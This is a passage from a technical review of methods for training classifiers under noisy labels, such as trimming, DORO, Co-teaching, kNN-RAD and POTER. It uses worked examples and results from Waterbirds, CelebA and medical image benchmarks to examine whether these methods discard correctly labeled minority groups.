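POTER depends most directly on trusted data. Jo and colleagues name this as a limitation and leave open what to do when a group is missing from the validation set. The Waterbirds validation set is also generous, with 133 waterbirds on land compared with 56 in the training set, and all its labels are correct in these experiments. A developer with such a set could refit the last layer on it directly instead of using it to weight the noisy data. Jo and colleagues' main comparison includes last-layer retraining, but on group-labeled *training* examples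 and only without added noise. Until someone compares POTER with a refit on the same trusted images, it is unclear how much of its resistance to noise comes from optimal transport and how much from having those images.

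## Whether outlier-robust fixes discard real minorities

POTER needs trusted examples of each minority group. Trimming and most of the other repairs use only the training data, which creates a problem that no better algorithm can solve.

### Two explanations for the same data

Suppose 5% of a dataset is a cluster of birds that look like landbirds but are labeled "waterbird". If they belong to an uncommon waterbird species, the labels are correct and a classifier should learn them, but if an annotator made the same mistake every time, it should ignore them. As in the earlier choice between models A and B, the training data are identical in both cases, so a method that uses only these data will be wrong in one of them, whether it uses losses, gradients or distances. In the Waterbirds dataset, the landbirds whose names contain "tern" are a real cluster of such mistakes.

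Dmitriev, Buhai and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups*, made a similar argument precise for the task of estimating the center of each group in a dataset. Let k be the number of real groups, w the share of the smallest one and ε the share of outliers. If ε is well below w, an algorithm can return k centers, each close to a real one. Once outliers are as common as the smallest group, they can form clusters that look exactly like groups of that size. A list that is sure to include every real group then needs at least

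k + ε/w

entries. With four real groups, the smallest with 2% of the data, and 6% outliers, the list needs seven entries, three of them false. Dmitriev and colleagues' algorithm comes close to this minimum if the groups are far enough apart and the user supplies a lower limit on their size. A researcher can inspect a list with a few false entries, but a training method has to decide how much weight each cluster gets.

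Further assumptions can settle whether a cluster is a real minority or a set of errors. If at most 2% of the data can be wrong, a cluster with 5% of the data must be mostly real. If errors are random, similar images should have a mixture of right and wrong labels. With 10% of labels flipped independently, the chance that 50 particular images all have wrong labels is 10⁻⁵⁰, so a large cluster whose images all have the same label is almost certainly real. kNN-RAD's vote among neighbors relies on the assumption that errors are random, which systematic errors violate.

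*Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (2021) assumes instead that the model is already close to the best possible classifier, and that examples of each class get the correct label more often than any particular wrong one. Among examples with the same recorded label, the correctly labeled ones then have lower losses than the mislabeled ones. But a model that relies on the background is far from the best classifier, so this result does not rule out discarding correctly labeled waterbirds on land because of their high losses.

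Extra data can replace assumptions. If the labels in a cluster are either all right or all wrong, an expert can find out which by checking a few images.

### A trimming example

Suppose that a dataset has 1,000 examples:

- 930 correctly labeled majority examples, with a loss of 0.2
- 20 majority examples with flipped labels, with a loss of 3
- 50 correctly labeled minority examples, of which 10 have a loss of 4 and 40 have a loss of 1.5

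Exactly 2% of the labels are wrong. Trimming the 2% of examples with the highest losses removes 20 examples, of which 10 are minority examples and 10 have flipped labels. This discards a fifth of the minority and leaves half of the errors in the data.

The next table gives the results for other trimming fractions. Its last two columns describe the tail that CVaR would train on after trimming, with α = 5%.

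| Share trimmed | Minority examples removed | Flipped examples removed | Minority share of tail | Flipped share of tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1% | 10 | 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 2% | 10 | 10 | 80% | 20% |
| 3% | 10 | 20 | 82% | 0% |
| 5% | 30 | 20 | 42% | 0% |
| 7% | 50 | 20 | 0% | 0% |

Trimming 1% removes only minority examples. Trimming 3% removes a fifth of the minority but gives the cleanest tail, so the minority as a whole may benefit. Trimming beyond 3% removes only additional valid examples, and at 7% no minority examples remain.

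If the 10 hardest minority examples resemble the other 40, the model can learn them by training on those 40, their losses fall, and DORO stops trimming them. If they form a subgroup of their own, the model may never train on them, and their losses stay high. This failure could be hard to notice, because a model that gets all 10 wrong can still reach 80% accuracy on the minority.

*Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels* recommends trimming each class separately in small-loss selection. This would stop a rare class from disappearing, but it does not protect a hidden group within a class. In the Waterbirds training set, 184 of the 3,682 landbirds are on water and 56 of the 1,113 waterbirds are on land, or 5% of each class. If a model relies entirely on the background, trimming 5% of each class removes almost exactly these two groups.

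*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) describes the same side effect in a related task. A detector decides whether a new data point is an outlier by comparing its score with those of a reference set, which should contain only normal points. If outliers have contaminated the set, a simple remedy is to delete the points with the highest scores, but this can delete normal points too. Suppose the set has 1,000 points, the 20 highest scores belong to outliers, and a user deletes the top 40. This also removes the 20 most unusual normal points, so a test meant to flag 1% of normal data flags about 3%.

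The paper's alternative, Label-Trim, does not require annotators to check the whole reference set. In the trimming example, annotators would also need to check only the 30 examples with the highest losses to find all 20 flipped labels, and they could keep the 10 minority examples.

### The trimming fraction on CelebA

Worst-group accuracy also rose and then fell on real data when Zhai and colleagues varied ε on CelebA with α fixed at 0.2. It peaked at ε = 0.5% for both versions of DORO. The smallest group in their evaluation has about 0.8% of the data, or about three images in a batch of 400. At ε = 0.5%, DORO drops two images from each batch, which is usually too few to remove the whole group, but with ε above 0.8% it could remove the whole group.

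Zhai and colleagues guess that the peak marks the real noise level. They may be right, but in the trimming example, removing 3% left the cleanest tail even though only 2% of the labels were wrong. The decline after the peak is what we would expect if DORO had begun to trim more of the minority, but the accuracy figures alone cannot confirm this.

Average accuracy fell slightly as ε grew, so a developer who used it to choose ε would have trimmed as little as possible and missed the best value.

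A wide tail may have limited the damage. With ε at 1%, both versions of DORO did best at α = 0.25, about 30 times the smallest group's share. If DORO trims part of a small group, the rest of the group is still likely to be among the hardest quarter of the remaining images. If α were 0.8%, the group's actual share, the tail would be smaller than the trimmed part, and a group that had lost its hardest images could have none in the tail.

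DORO's trimming raised the average worst-group score on every dataset that Zhai and colleagues tested, which would be hard to explain if it had discarded most of the worst group. But they used group labels to choose how much to trim (ε), which rules out values that clearly harm a known minority. The gains show that some amount of trimming can be safe, though a developer without group labels may not be able to find it.

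Zeng and colleagues object that DORO assumes outliers have higher losses than minority examples, an assumption that real data can easily violate. They illustrate this with a small artificial dataset in which the losses of an outlier and the minority overlap. Counting the trimmed examples in each group would be a better test, and it would be easy on CelebA, where every image has a gender label. Zhai and colleagues' main results do not include such a count, and there appears to be none for other methods that trim inside DRO.

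### Direct counts for rare classes

The closest evidence comes from rare classes. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods for noisy labels on seven medical datasets in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*. One dataset was DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion photographs in seven classes of very unequal size. They changed about 20% of its training labels, using a neural network's mistakes to choose plausible wrong labels.

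One of the methods was Co-teaching, which trains two networks at once. In each batch, each network picks the examples with the lowest losses, and the other network trains on them. The method takes the noise rate as given and uses it to decide how many examples to keep.

Co-teaching kept almost every correctly labeled example of the largest class, but it discarded all the correctly labeled examples of two rare classes early in training, and accuracy on both fell to zero. The correctly labeled examples in these two classes had higher losses than most of the mislabeled examples in the dataset. DISC, which selects examples by the model's confidence in their labels, discarded all the correctly labeled examples of one of the two classes.

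Overall accuracy can hide this damage. With about half of the labels wrong, Co-teaching finished training at 65.7% accuracy on DermaMNIST, compared with 55.4% for ordinary training, yet it did worse than ordinary training on most of the smaller classes.

Small-loss selection does not always fail this badly. On PathMNIST, whose classes are roughly balanced, Co-teaching kept nearly all the correctly labeled examples even when half of the labels were wrong. At 20% noise, it also beat ordinary training on two other unbalanced datasets, of blood cells and abdominal scans. Selection therefore discards a rare class only if its examples are also hard for the model at the time.

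Selection can make that difficulty worse. *Understanding and Mitigating the Bias in Sample Selection* (2024) found that models tend to have large losses or inconsistent predictions on rare classes, so selection leaves a less balanced training set. The next model trains on even fewer rare examples and does worse on them, so selection discards more. DORO re-evaluates every example whenever it appears in a batch, so it can escape this cycle, but only if training on other examples lowers the loss on the ones it dropped.

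*Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) treats a large loss as uncertain evidence that an example is mislabeled. It averages each example's loss over several rounds of training, so that one bad round matters less, and makes the networks more likely to select some examples with large losses. This gives the networks a chance to learn rare examples, but it also lets in some mislabeled ones.

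Ma and colleagues' counts are for classes, which a developer can see. Their proposed method, MedSSL, sets a separate selection threshold for each class. A developer can't do this for groups they don't know about, so hidden groups may be at greater risk of being discarded.

### Do the flags fall on disadvantaged groups?

Many data-cleaning tools use confident learning, which looks for label errors among examples whose recorded label the model considers improbable. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning*, warn that examples from underrepresented groups can get low probabilities even when their labels are correct. Their method relaxes the thresholds to keep more of these examples. It also trains a separate network on each group, so it needs group labels, unlike methods designed to work without them.

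Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, ran common error detectors on five datasets about income, credit and heart disease. They compared how often the detectors flagged examples from groups defined by sex, race and age. In most cases, the label-error detector flagged a larger share of the privileged group than of the disadvantaged one. For outliers, the pattern depended on the detector and on how the researchers defined the groups.

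This is evidence against the idea that filters always remove disadvantaged people. It does not contradict Zhang and colleagues, because a group whose outcomes are easy to predict will have few members with a high loss, whether or not the group is disadvantaged. Many of the groups were also large, whereas blond men make up only about 1% of CelebA.

Guha and colleagues had no verified labels to check the flags against, so the flags may also be wrong. They suggest that the detectors may recognize only the kinds of error that affect the majority. If so, few flags in a disadvantaged group would mean that the detectors had missed its errors.

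They then trained more than 26,000 models to measure the effects of cleaning. Flipping the flagged labels improved accuracy in most cases. It tended to narrow the gap between groups in recall (the share of people with a good outcome whom the model identifies) but widen the gap in precision (the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct). Replacing outlying values with typical ones usually made no significant difference to fairness, and when it did, it more often made fairness worse. So cleaning can change how well a model works for a group even when that group is not flagged more often than others.

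### Repairs that keep every example

A method can neglect a minority group without removing any examples. Noise-robust losses such as mean absolute error give little influence to examples whose labels the model gives low probability, including correctly labeled waterbirds on land, so in practice they can act as soft trimming.

*Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) tested one robust loss and two other methods for noisy labels on a two-class version of the CIFAR-10 photographs, in which 30% of the examples formed an artificial minority. It measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Calibration held up for the majority as long as fewer than 25% of the labels were wrong, but for the minority it was sensitive to label errors even at low rates. This result is about calibration rather than accuracy, and a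 30% minority is far larger than those in Waterbirds or CelebA.

Label errors are also harder to correct on rare examples. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) finds that standard treatments for label noise are more likely to fail on inputs that appear rarely in the data. Suppose each label has a 20% chance of being wrong, and we correct an input's labels by majority vote. If the input appears 25 times, the majority is wrong about once in 2,700 cases. With three appearances, it is wrong about 10% of the time, and with one appearance, 20%. Rare inputs therefore keep more of their errors even if annotators are equally careful with every group. The paper adds that a mistake on a rare input has little effect on overall performance, so such mistakes are hard to detect from the average score.

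### Errors confined to minorities

The calculation changes if the minority's labels are also less accurate than those of other groups. Jo and colleagues tested this by flipping labels only in the minority groups (waterbirds on land and landbirds on water in Waterbirds, and blond men in CelebA). The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Minority labels flipped | Waterbirds: kNN-RAD | Waterbirds: POTER | CelebA: kNN-RAD | CelebA: POTER |
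|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.1 | 90.0 | 79.4 | 90.6 |
| 20% | 77.5 | 89.0 | 76.9 | 88.0 |
| 30% | 72.6 | 86.4 | 73.3 | 87.6 |
| 40% | 52.9 | 84.8 | 70.4 | 87.2 |
| 50% | 17.9 | 82.4 | 73.0 | 87.2 |
| 60% | 7.5 | 78.3 | 63.7 | 84.8 |

Very few wrong labels can do this much harm. Even when 60% of minority labels are flipped, only 144 of the 4,795 Waterbirds labels (3%) are wrong. In CelebA, the share is about 0.5%. At a 30% rate, flipping only minority labels changes 72 Waterbirds labels, while symmetric noise changes about 1,440. Yet kNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy was similar, at 72.6% with minority-only flips and 68.9% with symmetric noise.

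kNN-RAD's vote helps only if most of the neighbors' labels are right. Suppose that all 25 neighbors of a minority image come from its own group. If 40% of the group's labels are wrong, the vote lowers the error rate to about 15%. If 60% are wrong, the vote *raises* it to about 85%, because it overwrites most of the remaining correct labels. The tipping point is 50%, and kNN-RAD's largest drop on Waterbirds, 35 points, came between 40% and 50%.

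Neighbors from other groups can bring the tipping point down. Suppose that 15 of the 25 neighbors of a waterbird on land are also waterbirds on land, and the other 10 are landbirds on land, which share its background. If a share η of the minority labels is wrong and all majority labels are right, the expected number of votes for "landbird" is

10 + 15η

This is a majority once η exceeds about 17%. Under symmetric noise, some of the landbirds' labels are flipped too, so the expected number is 10(1 − η) + 15η, which is a majority only when η exceeds 50%. Errors in the majority's labels partly cancel those in the minority's. Concentrated errors are not offset in this way, which may be why so few of them do so much harm. This would also help to explain why kNN-RAD was already losing accuracy at 20%, but not why accuracy declined much less on CelebA, where Jo and colleagues corrupted only one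 group.

Trimming could do even worse with errors of this kind. A waterbird on land with a flipped label counts as a landbird on land, which is what a model that relies on the background predicts. Mislabeled minority images therefore have low losses, while correctly labeled ones have high losses. At the 60% rate, Waterbirds has 144 mislabeled minority images and 96 correctly labeled ones. If the model relied entirely on the background, trimming the 2% of images with the highest losses would remove all 96 correctly labeled minority images and none of the mislabeled ones. Jo and colleagues tested only kNN-RAD and POTER in this setting, so it is unclear how closely DORO would follow this pattern.

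POTER holds up better because its reference set shows what correctly labeled minority images look like. To get much weight, a waterbird on land that is mislabeled "landbird" would have to resemble the reference images of landbirds on water, but it differs from them in both bird and background. The roughly 22 waterbirds on land that still have correct labels get a lot of weight because they closely match their own reference images.

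The reference set can be small and can contain errors. On Waterbirds without added training noise, POTER reached 89.8% worst-group accuracy with about 60 reference images, compared with 90.9% with all 599. Worst-group accuracy was still 82.5% when Jo and colleagues flipped 30% of the reference labels, which meant that about 60% of the images labeled "waterbird" showed landbirds.

POTER reached 89.3% without group labels, using the whole validation set as its reference and choosing settings by average accuracy. That result probably depends on the balanced backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set. A validation set with the same imbalance as the training data would contain few minority images, and average accuracy would barely reflect performance on them.

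A minority that is missing from the reference set gets no such help. Its images may lie as far from the reference images of their class as mislabeled images do, in which case POTER would give them just as little weight.
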